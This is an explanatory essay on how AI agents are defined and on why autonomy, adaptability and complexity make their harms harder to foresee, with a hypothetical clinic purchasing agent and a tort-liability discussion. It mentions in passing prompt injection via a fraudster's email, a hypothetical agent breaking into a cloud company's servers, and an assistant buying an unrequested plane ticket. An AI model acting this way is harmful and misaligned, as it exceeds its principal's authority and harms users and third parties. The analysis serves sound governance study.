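# Defining AI agents by autonomy, adaptability and complexity, and why these properties make harm harder to foresee

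## What is an AI agent made of, and what does it mean to foresee a harm?

An AI agent is an AI system that chooses and carries out actions towards a goal. A user can give an agent a task, such as booking a holiday or fixing a fault in a program, and leave it to work through the steps, whereas a chatbot answers with text and the user decides what to do next. To complete its task, the agent may open web pages, edit files, send messages or spend money. Businesses already use agents to write software, answer customers and handle routine office work such as scheduling. Researchers disagree about which systems count as agents, but most systems called agents today are built in the same basic way.

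Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026) observe in *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, a survey of 30 widely used agents, that chatbots often cause harm when a human acts on their output, for example by running malicious code. An agent can act directly, so it can cause harm without that human step. People who build and use agents therefore have to try to foresee harm, and how well they can do so is disputed.

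### The parts of an agent

Most current agents are built around a large language model, a program that takes in text and produces text. A language model cannot look up a price or send an email by itself, so additional software, called the scaffold, turns some of its text into action. *Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) uses the term broadly to cover extra instructions, memory, planning mechanisms and access to outside tools. Some engineers divide this software more finely. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a study for the Australian government, uses "harness" for the component that keeps the model running in a cycle and "scaffold" for the software that adds tools and other services. The broader sense is enough to follow most of the debate.

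A tool is any outside program or service that the agent can use, such as a search engine, a database or a payment system. The scaffold gives the model a list of tools with descriptions. When the model outputs a request to use one, the scaffold runs the tool and adds the result to the model's next input. The model then produces another output, which may contain another request.

Reid and colleagues describe the resulting cycle as planning, acting, observing the outcome and repeating, and they do not count a system without one as an agent. The cycle lets an agent try a different approach when the first one fails. It also makes each step depend on the results of earlier steps, which nobody knows when the task begins.

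Some parts of an agent do not vary in this way. *Legal Responsibility for AI Agents* (2026), by a working group of lawyers and officials brought together by Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), points out that many systems combine a language model with ordinary software that follows fixed rules. A rule that blocks all payments above a certain sum works the same way every time, while a model's choice of whom to pay may vary.

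Words such as "plan" and "choose" need care here. When Reid and colleagues write that an agent plans, they mean that it produces outputs people would associate with planning if a human had produced them, not that it understands or intends anything.

In 2025, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, tested an agent of this type by having it run a small shop in its San Francisco office. Willison, in *Project Vend*, reproduces part of the agent's instructions. According to these instructions, the model owned a vending machine and had to make a profit by stocking popular products from wholesalers. It would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero, and it should not order much more than the machine could hold. Researchers call this underspecification, which means giving a system a goal without saying how to reach it.

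The tools mattered as much as the instructions. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) reports that the company later gave the agent a web browser for comparing suppliers and better stock records, which showed what each item had cost. The company withheld any means of payment so that a human would check each purchase first.

### One order at a clinic

A small medical clinic might use a similar agent but let it pay. The agent can read the clinic's stock database, search suppliers' websites, send and receive email, and charge the clinic's card. The office manager's one standing instruction to it is to keep the clinic supplied with everyday materials at a reasonable price. An order for gloves might go as follows.

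1. On Monday morning the scaffold starts the cycle by passing the manager's instruction to the model. The model's first output is a request to read the stock database. The result shows nine boxes of examination gloves, and the clinic uses three a day.
2. The model next requests a search of suppliers' prices. The clinic's usual supplier charges £6.20 a box and delivers in five days, which is too late. Another supplier, new to the clinic, charges £5.40 and delivers in two days, but sells no fewer than 50 boxes at a time.
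3. The model writes an email asking the new supplier whether it can deliver by Wednesday, and the scaffold sends it.
4. The supplier replies in the afternoon that it can. The scaffold adds the reply to the model's input.
5. The model requests a card payment of £270 for 50 boxes, and the scaffold makes the payment.
6. A receipt comes back. The model records the expected delivery in the stock database, and the cycle ends.

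The manager may learn of the order only when the boxes arrive. Neither she nor the programmers who built the agent picked the supplier or the quantity. The agent chose both based on the stock level, the prices and the supplier's email, none of which she knew when she wrote her instruction. If the new supplier had taken a day longer to reply, the same instruction might have led to a different order.

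The clinic could change this by adding an approval checkpoint, where the scaffold holds a request until a person agrees to it. Anthropic's shop had a human check at the step where the clinic has none. IMDA's working group describes a looser arrangement, in which staff review an agent's purchases once a week and the company's contracts let it cancel any purchase within that time. This would suit some goods better than gloves, which the clinic would already have opened by the end of the week.

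### The people around the agent

Several people and organisations contributed to that order. The developer is whoever builds the system, and there may be more than one. In the clinic's case, an AI company trained the language model and a software firm built the purchasing agent around it. Chan and colleagues count both as developers. IMDA lists providers of tools and of agent-building platforms separately, because each controls a different part of the system.

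The deployer is whoever puts the system into service, here the clinic. The user is whoever gives it tasks, here the office manager. The deployer and the user need not belong to the same organisation. When a company offers a personal assistant to the public, the company is the deployer and its customers are the users.

Lawyers call the person or organisation on whose behalf an agent acts the principal. In the glove order, the clinic is the principal. The term comes from the law of agency, under which one legal person can authorise another to deal with outsiders. An AI agent is only partly comparable to a human agent, because it is not a legal person and cannot itself be held liable for a loss.

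The last group is third parties, who are affected by the agent but did not set it to work. The glove supplier is one, and so is a patient whose name the agent copies into an email to a supplier. Contract law gives third parties little protection because, as IMDA notes, ordinarily only the parties to a contract can enforce it. A patient could not rely on the software firm's promises to the clinic and might have to sue for negligence instead. Abungu (2026) treats responsibility for physical harm as the main legal question that autonomous agents raise.

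These parties know different things. The AI company may have tested its model for months without ever hearing of the clinic. The manager knows what happens when a clinic runs out of gloves, but she cannot inspect the model. One party could easily foresee a harm that another may never think of, so calling a harm foreseeable makes little sense without asking who could foresee it. Control is just as uneven. *Position*, a workshop paper by Pan, Swaroop and colleagues on legal liability for agents, has "Who is best able to prevent harms?" as one of its two main questions.

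### Prediction, foresight and prevention

People often call AI agents unpredictable, which in the narrowest sense means that nobody can say what a particular agent will do next. Neither the clinic's manager nor the software firm could have named the supplier on Monday morning. An agent may act differently even in identical circumstances, because language models usually generate text with some randomness. In *The Perils of Agency*, Lee, He and colleagues (2026) describe an IBM developer who replaced a fixed keyword search with an agent that wrote its own search queries. The agent handled a wider range of questions, but "at a cost of repeatability".

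Foreseeing a kind of harm takes much less knowledge than foreseeing a particular incident. Anyone who connects software to a payment card can see that it might pay the wrong firm or the wrong amount. The manager can foresee this without knowing which supplier the agent will use tomorrow.

A person can also predict what an agent will do without foreseeing the harm. Suppose the manager has noticed that the agent always buys the cheapest gloves in the right size. She can predict the next order quite confidently, but she may not think about latex until a patient with an allergy reacts to the new gloves. Even if she overlooked the harm, it can still have been foreseeable to a reasonable person in her position.

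Foreseeing a harm is also different from being able to prevent it. The manager may know that the agent could make a wrong payment but be asleep when it makes one. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 experts, says that the failures of agents can be more damaging than those of other AI systems partly because humans have fewer chances to step in.

However, preventing harm does not always require foreseeing it in detail. If the clinic's bank limits the card to £500 a week, the clinic cannot lose more than that on the card each week, even if nobody imagined the cause. The limit would not keep a patient's name out of an email, though, and it might block a large order that the clinic badly needed. Careful people also cannot count on preventing every harm. IMDA's working group considered a case in which a personal assistant agent broke into a cloud company's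 servers, and accepted that this could have happened even though everyone involved had taken reasonable care.

One more distinction runs through arguments about foresight. A kind of harm is a general type of damage, such as a wrong payment. A route to harm is the particular chain of events that produces it. The clinic's agent could make a wrong payment by many routes:

- It might read a price per carton as a price per box.
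- It might order twice because the first receipt arrived late.
- It might follow instructions that a fraudster has hidden in an email, a form of attack called prompt injection.

The manager could quickly name the kind of harm, but she could never be sure she had listed every route to it. Developers face the same difficulty. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* concludes that they often cannot anticipate the specific ways their models will fail, and that testing before release cannot reveal every future failure. These findings mostly concern routes, and leave open whether people can foresee the kinds of harm those routes lead to.

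IMDA's paper makes a similar distinction, using the example of an agent that trades on a company's behalf. The company might not foresee that the agent would take money from other users' accounts, but it would foresee that trading could cause financial losses. Negligence law generally requires the kind of harm to be foreseeable, but not the precise way it came about. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) applies this rule to agents.

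IMDA's working group acknowledged that the line is not always easy to draw. The broad description "financial loss" covers almost anything that could go wrong with the clinic's card, while the narrow one, "a payment to a fraudster posing as a glove supplier", already describes most of a route. Two people can agree on every fact of an incident and still disagree about whether anyone could have foreseen it, because one is thinking of the broad description and the other of the narrow one.

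### The claim about three properties

Before most of today's agents existed, people already worried about whether AI's harms could be foreseen. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) cites scholars who contend that anticipating harms from autonomous AI is both more important and more difficult. Interface's *An Autonomy-Based Classification* (2025), a policy brief on liability, argues that agents may become much less predictable than other AI systems because they interact with their surroundings on their own. The harms they cause may then often be unforeseeable, and it is not obvious that greater care would have prevented them.

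Pan and colleagues organise their analysis around three properties of AI systems. Autonomy is how far a system decides and acts without human direction or approval, as when the clinic's agent pays without asking. Adaptability is how far it changes its behaviour in response to new circumstances or information, as when it turns to a new supplier because the usual one is too slow. Complexity is how many goals, actions, components and surroundings interact to produce an outcome, as when the glove order involved a model, a database, two suppliers, an email exchange and a card payment. In *Position*, another version of the paper, Dunlop, Pan and colleagues explain that they study properties because there is no universally accepted definition of an agent.

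The central claim is that the autonomy, adaptability and complexity of AI systems make their harmful outcomes harder to foresee or prevent. It applies to systems used for real decisions, whether or not everyone would call them agents.

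## How have AI agents been defined, and where do the definitions disagree?

Computer scientists disagreed about what "agent" meant long before language models could use tools. Wooldridge and Jennings (1995), in *Intelligent Agents*, repeat the computer scientist Carl Hewitt's remark that "what is an agent?" embarrasses people who build agents just as "what is intelligence?" embarrasses other AI researchers. They thought the lack of an agreed definition might not matter while people were building useful systems, but they worried that "agent" could become a "noise" term. Bent (2025), in *The Term 'Agent' Has Been Diluted Beyond Utility and Requires Redefinition*, argues that the confusion now makes research hard to compare and could mislead policymakers. Bent gives the example of two papers about "agents" from one AI conference. One connected several language models to make medical decisions,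 and the other trained software by trial and error on tasks such as hide and seek.

The definitions differ mainly in which properties they require. Four systems help show the differences: a thermostat, a factory robot arm that picks up parts from fixed places, a chatbot without tools, and the clinic's purchasing agent.

### Sensing, acting and having an agenda

The broadest well-known definition comes from Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's textbook *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach* (1995), which defines an agent as anything that can be viewed as perceiving its environment through sensors and acting on it through effectors. A thermostat fits, since it measures the temperature and switches the heating. In *Is it an Agent, or just a Program?*, Franklin and Graesser (1996) point out that every computer program fits too, if receiving input counts as sensing and producing output counts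 as acting. Russell and Norvig might not have objected, because they offered the idea as "a tool for analyzing systems" and did not mean it to divide the world into agents and non-agents.

Franklin and Graesser wanted a definition that would separate agents from ordinary programs. They defined an autonomous agent as a system that is part of an environment, senses it and acts on it over time, pursues its own agenda, and acts in ways that affect what it will sense later. The agenda can be a goal that a designer built in, but the agent must not need anyone else to supply its input or to interpret and use its output.

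Franklin and Graesser test their definition on a payroll program, which fails. The program takes in data about the real world and produces payments, but its output does not normally affect what it senses next. It also runs once and then stops until somebody calls it again. A spell checker fails for the same reasons, though one that corrects mistakes as a writer types might pass. A thermostat passes, because switching on the heating changes the temperature it measures next. Franklin and Graesser accept this odd result as a risk of proposing any definition.

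The clinic's agent fits the definition more clearly, because its email to the new supplier prompted a reply, which it then acted on. The plain chatbot doesn't fit, because it waits for a person to type something and relies on a person to use the answer. The only doubt about the clinic's agent is its timing, since it starts on Monday morning and stops once the receipt arrives. When discussing a rival definition, Franklin and Graesser ask whether a payroll program that started itself on a certain day of the month would count, and they leave the question open.

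### Weak and strong agency

Wooldridge and Jennings distinguish a weak notion of agency from a stronger one. In the weak notion, an agent has four properties:

- **Autonomy:** it operates without direct intervention and has some control over its actions and internal state.
- **Social ability:** it interacts with other agents, and possibly with people.
- **Reactivity:** it perceives its environment and responds to changes in good time.
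- **Pro-activeness:** it takes the initiative in pursuing goals and does not only react.

They call this notion relatively uncontentious, but it is stricter than Franklin and Graesser's definition. It excludes thermostats, which don't communicate with others or take the initiative.

The stronger notion adds concepts usually applied to humans, such as belief, intention and obligation. This need not mean that the software has a mind. Wooldridge and Jennings draw on the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who coined the term "intentional system" for anything whose behaviour one can predict by attributing beliefs and desires to it. Almost anything qualifies, even a light switch, which one could describe as a cooperative agent that passes current whenever it believes somebody wants it to. That description is consistent but pointless, because a switch already has a simpler mechanical explanation. Wooldridge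 and Jennings therefore reserve the word "agent" for systems whose simplest consistent description needs terms like these.

On this view, agency depends partly on the observer. The clinic's office manager may naturally think that the agent "wanted" cheaper gloves and "believed" the supplier's email, because nobody could give her a usable mechanical explanation of a language model. An engineer who had such an explanation would need those words less.

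### Changing the rules

Floridi and Sanders (2004), in *On the Morality of Artificial Agents*, propose three criteria for agents. A system is interactive if it responds to a stimulus by changing its state, autonomous if it can change its state without a stimulus, and adaptable if it can change the "transition rules" by which its state changes. A thermostat is interactive but neither autonomous nor adaptable, because it changes only when the temperature does and always follows the same rule. Pan and colleagues' analysis also includes properties called autonomy and adaptability.

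Whether a system meets these criteria depends on what Floridi and Sanders call the level of abstraction, the set of features an observer chooses to consider. Suppose the clinic's manager looks only at the orders. The agent's rules seem to her to have changed, because it bought from one supplier for months and then switched to another. An engineer who looks at the language model sees the same fixed model producing the orders to both suppliers from different inputs. Both descriptions are accurate, so an agent can look adaptable to the people who rely on it even though its developer would say that nothing in it has changed.

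The criteria may still be too easy to meet. In *From AI to Octopi and Back*, Figà-Talamanca argues that an octopus's tentacles satisfy all three, as part of a case against treating existing AI systems as agents comparable to humans or other organisms. If a tentacle qualifies, the criteria may apply to parts of agents as well as whole ones.

### Acting differently if the world worked differently

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines agents roughly as systems that would adapt their behaviour if their actions influenced the world in a different way. By this definition, a firm that sets its prices to maximise profit is an agent, because it would set them differently if it learned that its customers cared more about price. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe reduces the flow of water very well, but it is not an agent because it would not change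 if the pipe were wider.

Their worked example is a mouse in the middle of a row of three squares. The cheese is in the right-hand square with probability 0.9 and otherwise in the left-hand one. The floor is icy, so the mouse reaches the side it chooses with probability 0.75 and slips to the other side the rest of the time. If it chooses right, its chance of finding the cheese is

0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70.

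If the mouse chooses left, its chance of getting the cheese is only 0.30. If an experimenter then cuts the probability that the cheese is on the right to 0.1, the two figures swap, and a mouse that knows about the change goes left. The mouse is an agent because its choice depends on how its actions lead to cheese.

However, the mouse can adjust only if it has a chance to learn about the change, as when the experimenter changes the odds over many trials. If the experimenter moves the cheese once, after the mouse has formed a habit of going right, it will still go right, whether or not it is an agent. Kenton and colleagues build this distinction into a procedure for finding agents by experiment. A researcher changes how parts of a system work, observes which behaviours adjust, and infers which parts make decisions and what those decisions aim at.

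For Kenton and colleagues, a thermostat is not an agent, because it would not adapt if someone altered the heater so that it cooled the room. The thermostat together with the process that created it is an agent, because its designers would have built it differently had they known about the change. Kenton and colleagues say the same of most systems trained by reinforcement learning, a method that rewards a system for successful actions. The training process adapts to a changed world, but the finished system usually does not, because its policy no longer changes.

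It is less clear how this applies to the clinic's agent. Its language model is also fixed once training ends, which seems to rule it out. Yet if someone tells the agent in plain English that the cheaper supplier has stopped delivering, its next order will probably change. Kenton and colleagues mention this ease of communication when they explain why humans reliably pass their test.

In *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory*, Miehling, Ramamurthy and colleagues (2025) say that a system has "functional agency" if it generates actions towards an objective, represents how actions relate to outcomes, and adapts when that relation changes. Systems can meet each condition to different degrees. A language model has learned associations between prompts and responses, and it adapts by using the context of the conversation. A self-driving car models how steering and braking will affect its position. Some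 robotic grippers update their own settings after a failed grasp, while humans can also imagine what would have happened if they had acted differently and rethink their whole approach.

Miehling and colleagues exclude the thermostat because it has no model of outcomes and cannot adapt, and they do not appeal to its designers to make it count as an agent. However, they credit even a plain language model with a modest degree of agency. Their account concerns how a system pursues a goal, which someone else may have set, and does not address whether the system experiences anything.

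### Acting for someone else

Some computer scientists have used "agent" much as lawyers do, to mean something that acts for a principal. Franklin and Graesser noticed that definitions at the time mixed this meaning with the more general one of something that acts. IBM, for example, described intelligent agents as software that carries out operations on behalf of a user or another program with some independence. Franklin and Graesser defined only the general meaning, reasoning that acting for someone else is one way of acting.

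Something can be an agent in one sense but not the other. Franklin and Graesser's classification of software agents includes computer viruses, which act without the permission of the people whose machines they enter. In the law of agency, permission is central. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025) note in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* that the principles of agency law cover the scope of an agent's authority, its duty of loyalty, what it must disclose and when it may delegate to a subagent. A lawyer looking at the glove order might ask whether anyone had authorised a purchase of 50 boxes, and the answer would not depend on whether the software sensed its environment or could change its own rules.

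Economists use principal–agent theory to study the difficulties of delegating work. The principal gives the agent a task without specifying how to do it, and the two have different incentives and information. *Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems* (Chan, Salganik and colleagues, 2023) uses this relationship as a guide to what makes software agentic, with humans as the principals and algorithmic systems as their agents.

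### Agency by degrees

Chan and colleagues decline to say where agency begins, but they describe four characteristics that tend to increase it, especially in combination. The first is how much underspecification a system can handle. The second, directness of impact, is how far its actions affect the world without human intervention. The third, goal-directedness, is how far it acts as if designed or trained to achieve a particular measurable objective. The fourth, long-term planning, is making decisions that depend on one another over time, or predictions about the distant future.

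Their example is a literature review. A person using a search engine types the queries, reads the papers, follows up references and writes the review. A more agentic system would take only the topic and do the searching itself. The person would no longer need to choose the relevant papers, and might not be able to choose them.

The four characteristics do not always increase together. Anthropic's shop agent planned further ahead than the clinic's agent, because it had to run a business over a long period and the clinic's agent only had to keep a cupboard stocked. But the clinic's agent had a more direct impact, because nobody checked its payments, while a human checked the shop agent's. Chan and colleagues do not weight the characteristics, so their definition does not show which agent has more agency overall.

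Kasirzadeh and Gabriel deal with this by giving each system a profile instead of a total. They compare seven definitions from computer science, including OpenAI's (Shavit and colleagues, 2023), and draw out four dimensions. These are autonomy, efficacy, goal complexity and generality, each scored from 0 to 5. Efficacy combines how much a system can change its environment with whether that environment is simulated, physical, or one it can affect only through people. Goal complexity rises as a system breaks a task into more subgoals and balances them against each other, and generality reflects the range of tasks it can handle. They apply the scheme to four systems, the two language models among them now quite old:

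| System | Autonomy | Efficacy | Goal complexity | Generality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go | 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| ChatGPT-3.5, without tools | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with tools | 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Waymo's self-driving car | 4 | 4 | 4 | 2 |

A single ranking of AI agents would hide how they differ. AlphaGo plays Go superbly but scores low on efficacy because it can change nothing outside the game. A self-driving car acts directly on the physical world but can do little except drive.

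The scores are rough. By the same rules, a thermostat would get a 3 for efficacy because it has a limited effect on a physical environment, the same score as a language model that can operate a computer. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel acknowledge that their efficacy scale is only a starting point and that its weightings may need adjusting for particular uses.

Chai and Railton (2025), in *Agency in Humans and AI*, also prefer profiles, but they base theirs on seven capacities: representation, goal-directedness, expectation, decision-making, planning, learning and autonomy. In their view, a motion-sensitive light switch has hardly any agency. A robot vacuum cleaner that learns the layout of a room and starts up when dust builds has a low agency profile, as does a sponge larva that swims towards light and looks for somewhere on a reef to settle. They see little reason to deny that either is an agent,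 so long as people keep its limits in mind.

Bent's definition combines minimum requirements with a scale. To count as an agent, a system must have a measurable and lasting effect on its environment, pursue goals through several planned steps, and keep an internal record of the state of its surroundings that persists between interactions. Bent then rates systems that meet these requirements as threshold, intermediate or advanced on five dimensions: environmental interaction, goal-directed behaviour, temporal coherence (consistent operation over time), learning and adaptation, and autonomy.

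One of Bent's examples, a personal assistant built on a language model, resembles the clinic's agent. The assistant manages a calendar, books travel and makes calls. Bent rates it intermediate on every dimension except learning and adaptation, where it only reaches the threshold. It can update a user's preferences but learns little else from experience. Someone who took adaptability to mean changing course when a supplier is slow might rate the assistant much higher.

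Bent considers objections that a strict boundary might exclude valuable research, that five dimensions might oversimplify complex systems, and that researchers might ignore any new standard. Bent replies that the current vagueness is worse than these risks, that others can add dimensions, and that researchers need to adopt the framework only as far as it proves useful. Bent's ratings are qualitative and, as the paper acknowledges, purely illustrative, so two people could rate the same system differently and have no way to settle the disagreement.

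### Attempts at measurement

In response, Lassiter and Bent (2026) group existing tests and formulas under the same five dimensions in *Defining AI Agents*. They have also put the collection online for researchers as the Agent Compendium.

Some of the measures are simple. The measure of prompt robustness compares a system's accuracy on its original instructions with its accuracy when someone rewords them without changing the meaning. If the clinic's agent completed 80 of 100 test orders correctly under the manager's wording and 60 under a reworded version, its score would be 60 ÷ 80, or 0.75. Another measure tracks whether an agent takes the same kinds of action in the same order each time. Lassiter and Bent give the example of an agent that handles returned goods by confirming receipt, restocking the item and refunding the customer. If something interrupts it halfway, the order of the steps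 determines what goes wrong. A third measure scores tool use. An agent gains a point for choosing the best tool, loses one for misusing a tool and loses half a point for overlooking a better one.

Among other gaps, Lassiter and Bent found no published way to track how agents fail at spatial reasoning. They add that a leaderboard covering nine agent benchmarks tests specific abilities, such as competitive programming, rather than the components of their five dimensions.

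Many of the measures Lassiter and Bent collected have a similar weakness, because they show how well a system performs rather than how much of an agent it is. A thermostat, for example, would do very well on consistency. They list cost per completed task under learning and adaptation, but a system can be cheap without having learned anything. The compendium is more useful for comparing two systems that everyone already calls agents than for deciding whether something is an agent.

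### Four systems, different verdicts

Applying the definitions to the four systems gives the following results.

| Definition | Thermostat | Factory robot arm | Plain chatbot | Clinic's agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Russell and Norvig | Yes | Yes | Yes, if handling text counts as sensing and acting | Yes |
| Franklin and Graesser | Yes | Yes | No | Yes, while its cycle runs |
| Wooldridge and Jennings, weak notion | No | No | No, it takes no initiative | Yes |
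| Floridi and Sanders | No | No, its rules stay fixed | No, it changes only when someone writes to it | Depends on the level of abstraction |
| Kenton and colleagues | Only together with its design process | Only together with its design process | Unclear | Unclear |
| Miehling and colleagues | No | No, unless it learns from failed grasps | To a modest degree | To some degree |
| Chan and colleagues | Very little agency | No agency | Little agency | More agency |
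| Bent | No | Yes, at the threshold | No | Probably |

Some of these verdicts come from the researchers themselves. Franklin and Graesser, Kenton and colleagues, and Miehling and colleagues all discuss thermostats. Miehling and colleagues also rate language models, and Bent rules out simple chatbots. The others are based on the wording of each definition and are open to argument, particularly those marked "unclear" in the table.

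The definitions conflict most sharply over factory robots. Chan and colleagues write that many factory robots are highly autonomous "but do not have agency", because they work within the confines of a factory and affect only the product they are making. Bent gives a robot arm that identifies and picks up parts as an example of a system at the threshold of being an agent. Both judgments fit poorly with the accounts they come from. Chan and colleagues had avoided treating agency as something a system either has or lacks, and Bent's minimum requirements include multi-step planning, which such an arm hardly needs.

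Researchers disagree about chatbots for a different reason. They agree about what a chatbot does, but not about whether changing a person's mind is a way of acting on the world. Bent excludes simple chatbots partly for having no meaningful effect on their environment. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel give ChatGPT-3.5 a 2 for efficacy because its answers can influence how people think and what they decide.

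### What the disagreement is about

Definitions disagree about whether to draw a line between agents and other systems or treat agency as a matter of degree, but the two approaches overlap. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel score everything by degrees, but they also say that something without a goal is not an agent. Franklin and Graesser draw a line while warning that real-world categories have fuzzy edges. In slides for a university course, Wooldridge, Parsons and Payne (2013) describe a program that tells users about new email as a trivial case because its decisions are trivial. Most of these researchers accept that some systems are more agent-like than others. A line is useful for deciding whether a rule applies to the clinic's software, which requires a yes or no, but a profile would be more informative for deciding how closely to watch it.

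Researchers also disagree about how much a definition should depend on a system's internal workings. Hardly any of these definitions require consciousness, and even Wooldridge and Jennings's strong notion can treat talk of beliefs as a convenient way to describe a machine. But Bent requires an internal record of the environment, and Miehling and colleagues require some representation of how actions lead to outcomes. Franklin and Graesser's definition mostly concerns what a system does in its environment. Kenton and colleagues rely on experiments that in principle don't require examining the system's internals, but the experimenter has to change how the world responds to the system and give it a chance to learn about the change. The clinic's manager could hardly do this with a commercial product. She can watch what her agent orders, but she would have to trust its developer about what it represents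 internally.

In several accounts, agency depends on a system's surroundings as well as its design. Franklin and Graesser say that a robot with only visual sensors is not an agent in the dark. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel point out that one language model can have very different profiles depending on its tools and where it is used. If a clinic took away its agent's payment card, the model would stay the same, but the agent would be less able to affect the clinic's finances.

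These disagreements are harder to see because the definitions share vocabulary. Wooldridge and Jennings use "autonomy" to mean operating without direct intervention, while Floridi and Sanders use it to mean changing state without a stimulus. In a later edition of their textbook, Russell and Norvig say that an agent lacks autonomy to the extent that it relies on its designer's knowledge instead of what it perceives and learns. By that standard, a factory robot that runs unattended for months may have almost no autonomy. Two researchers can therefore agree that autonomy makes a system dangerous but be thinking of different systems.

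### Does calling software an agent hide human responsibility?

Some critics think people should not call software an agent, however carefully they define the word, because doing so draws attention away from the humans who built and deployed it. Johnson and Verdicchio, whom Chan and colleagues quote, wrote in 2017 that the behaviour of computational artefacts is under the control of the humans who design them. They use the term "sociotechnical blindness" for the belief that AI systems came to be as they are without human intervention. For example, if a patient reacts badly to latex and the clinic explains that "the agent chose the gloves", it leaves out the manager who never mentioned allergies and the software firm that didn't include an approval step.

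Chan and colleagues share the concern about responsibility but reject the claim that designers have full control. They argue that software built with machine learning responds to its surroundings in ways its developers did not specify, and that this can produce outcomes nobody foresaw even when the program contains no bug. Insisting that designers have such control would hide a real source of harm. They also warn that people who rule out agency in software by definition will fail to notice when they are handing their own agency over to it.

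In discussing responsibility, Chan and colleagues compare software agents with employees. An employer can be liable for negligent hiring when a worker causes harm, and nobody thinks this makes the worker a mere instrument. Similarly, a company could be held responsible for its software's actions while accepting that the software has some agency. Chan and colleagues also want people to look beyond individual developers to the commercial pressures and company cultures that shape what developers build.

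This reply is a good answer to the idea that agency and human responsibility exclude each other, but it is less reassuring about how people will talk in practice. Chan and colleagues cite a survey in which respondents placed moral responsibility on developers and did not usually see AI systems as moral agents, but the survey asked about fictional robots. A company facing a real claim has an incentive to blame its software that those respondents lacked. The comparison with hiring is also less useful when a company chose its software carefully and did not expect the harm, because negligent hiring holds employers liable for their own carelessness in choosing or keeping a worker.

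The objection has more force against Floridi and Sanders, who go further and call some artificial systems moral agents. They consider an agent morally good if all its actions respect a certain threshold and evil if any action violates it, whether or not the agent has free will or mental states. They too separate moral agency from responsibility. *Ethics of Designing Artificial Agents* (2008), a reply to their work, asks whether an agent that changes its own programming could become so autonomous that its original designer is no longer responsible for what it does.

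## Can agents be defined by their properties and by where they are deployed?

Someone advising the clinic on its legal duties could spend a long time deciding which of these definitions its purchasing agent meets. Pan and colleagues propose leaving that question open, arguing that researchers can study a system's autonomy, complexity and adaptability without agreeing on the point at which it becomes an agent. Research on each property can help show which harms a developer could foresee and which precautions would be reasonable.

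The proposal concerns tort law, which lets an injured person seek compensation even from someone they have no contract with. If the clinic's agent bought gloves that hurt a patient, a court hearing a negligence claim would ask whether somebody had failed to take reasonable care. It would not need to decide whether the software met Franklin and Graesser's definition of an agent or Bent's.

### From research to precautions

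Pan and colleagues draw on machine learning research, which covers how AI systems behave, and research on human–computer interaction, which covers how people behave when they use those systems. They match findings from both to two categories in tort law, "foreseeable harms" and "reasonable actions".

Suppose experiments find that people who approve dozens of an agent's purchases a day stop reading the details. A software firm that knows this can foresee that a busy manager will approve a wrong order, so adding an approval button may not be enough. The firm could instead ask her to approve only unusual orders, which she would be more likely to read. Similar reasoning applies to the other properties. If agents that can switch suppliers sometimes switch to fraudulent ones, the firm could provide a list of approved sellers. If agents that combine information from several sources often confuse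 boxes with cartons, it could add a check that converts the units.

Interface says courts might care about such findings because judges consider academic research, along with industry standards and official guidance, when they decide what counts as reasonable care. Their expectations change as people learn more about a product's risks, so a published study can turn a harm that was once a surprise into one that a careful developer should have expected.

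If research on the three properties succeeds, it should gradually make the resulting harms easier to foresee, which is in some tension with the claim that these properties make harm harder to foresee. Both can be true if research lags behind the systems that companies deploy, or if studies reveal kinds of harm but not most of the ways they can come about. The method also helps little with a harm that nobody has studied.

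Even when a harm is easy to foresee, several parties may have been able to prevent it, and each can blame the others. *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems*, a 2023 OpenAI paper by Shavit, Agarwal and colleagues, describes a hypothetical user who asks an assistant to buy supplies for a Japanese cheesecake. The assistant buys an expensive plane ticket to Japan, and the user notices too late to get a refund. The developer could have made the model more reliable, and the deployer could have stopped it from acting without approval. The user could have refused to let it buy things, and the airline could have required a human's consent.

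Shavit and colleagues want developers, deployers and users to agree in advance on basic safety practices for each role, so that after an accident people can see who did not follow them. They believe most of these practices would make sense under many definitions of an agent.

### Where the three properties come from

The three properties closely resemble a list in the same OpenAI paper. Shavit and colleagues use "agenticness" to mean how well a system can adapt and reach complex goals in complex surroundings with little human supervision. They see no clear line between agents and other AI systems. They divide agenticness into four components and explain each by comparing two systems.

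A system that correctly answers questions about law and programming has greater goal complexity than one that only sorts them by subject. A system that plays any board game expertly has greater environmental complexity than one that only plays chess. Human customer-service staff are more adaptable than rule-based software because they can deal with requests that nobody planned for. A car that can drive itself in some circumstances has more "independent execution" than one that always needs a driver. Pan and colleagues' "complexity" combines goal complexity and environmental complexity, and their "autonomy" roughly corresponds to independent execution.

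The match is imperfect because Shavit and colleagues build success into their definitions. They measure independent execution by how reliably a system achieves its goals with little human help. By this measure, an agent that orders gloves unsupervised but often gets the size wrong scores lower than one that gets it right, even though the first poses more risk to the clinic. The two agents are equally autonomous if autonomy only means deciding and acting without human direction. Adaptability raises the same problem. An agent that cancelled every order in response to a small price rise would have changed its behaviour, but Shavit and colleagues would be unlikely to say it had adapted well.

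Interface's 2025 brief, which shares several authors with *Position*, changed the list again, to goal underspecification, action complexity and adaptability. Action complexity covers the scope and potential impact of what a system can do, including the tools it uses and the range of environments it works in. Adaptability includes making decisions that depend on one another over time, which Chan and colleagues had listed separately as long-term planning.

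Autonomy is missing from this list because Interface treats it as the result of the other characteristics. *Position* treats it as one of three separate properties. This difference affects any test of whether autonomy makes harm harder to foresee. If a study used Interface's 2025 meaning and found that more autonomous systems caused more surprises, nobody could tell whether the cause was a lack of supervision, the systems' adaptability or the complexity of their actions.

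The same five researchers presented both *Position* and an early version of Interface's brief at a 2024 conference. The early version proposed a scale of autonomy, which has five levels in the later brief. The researchers evidently saw no conflict between studying several properties and ranking agents by one of them.

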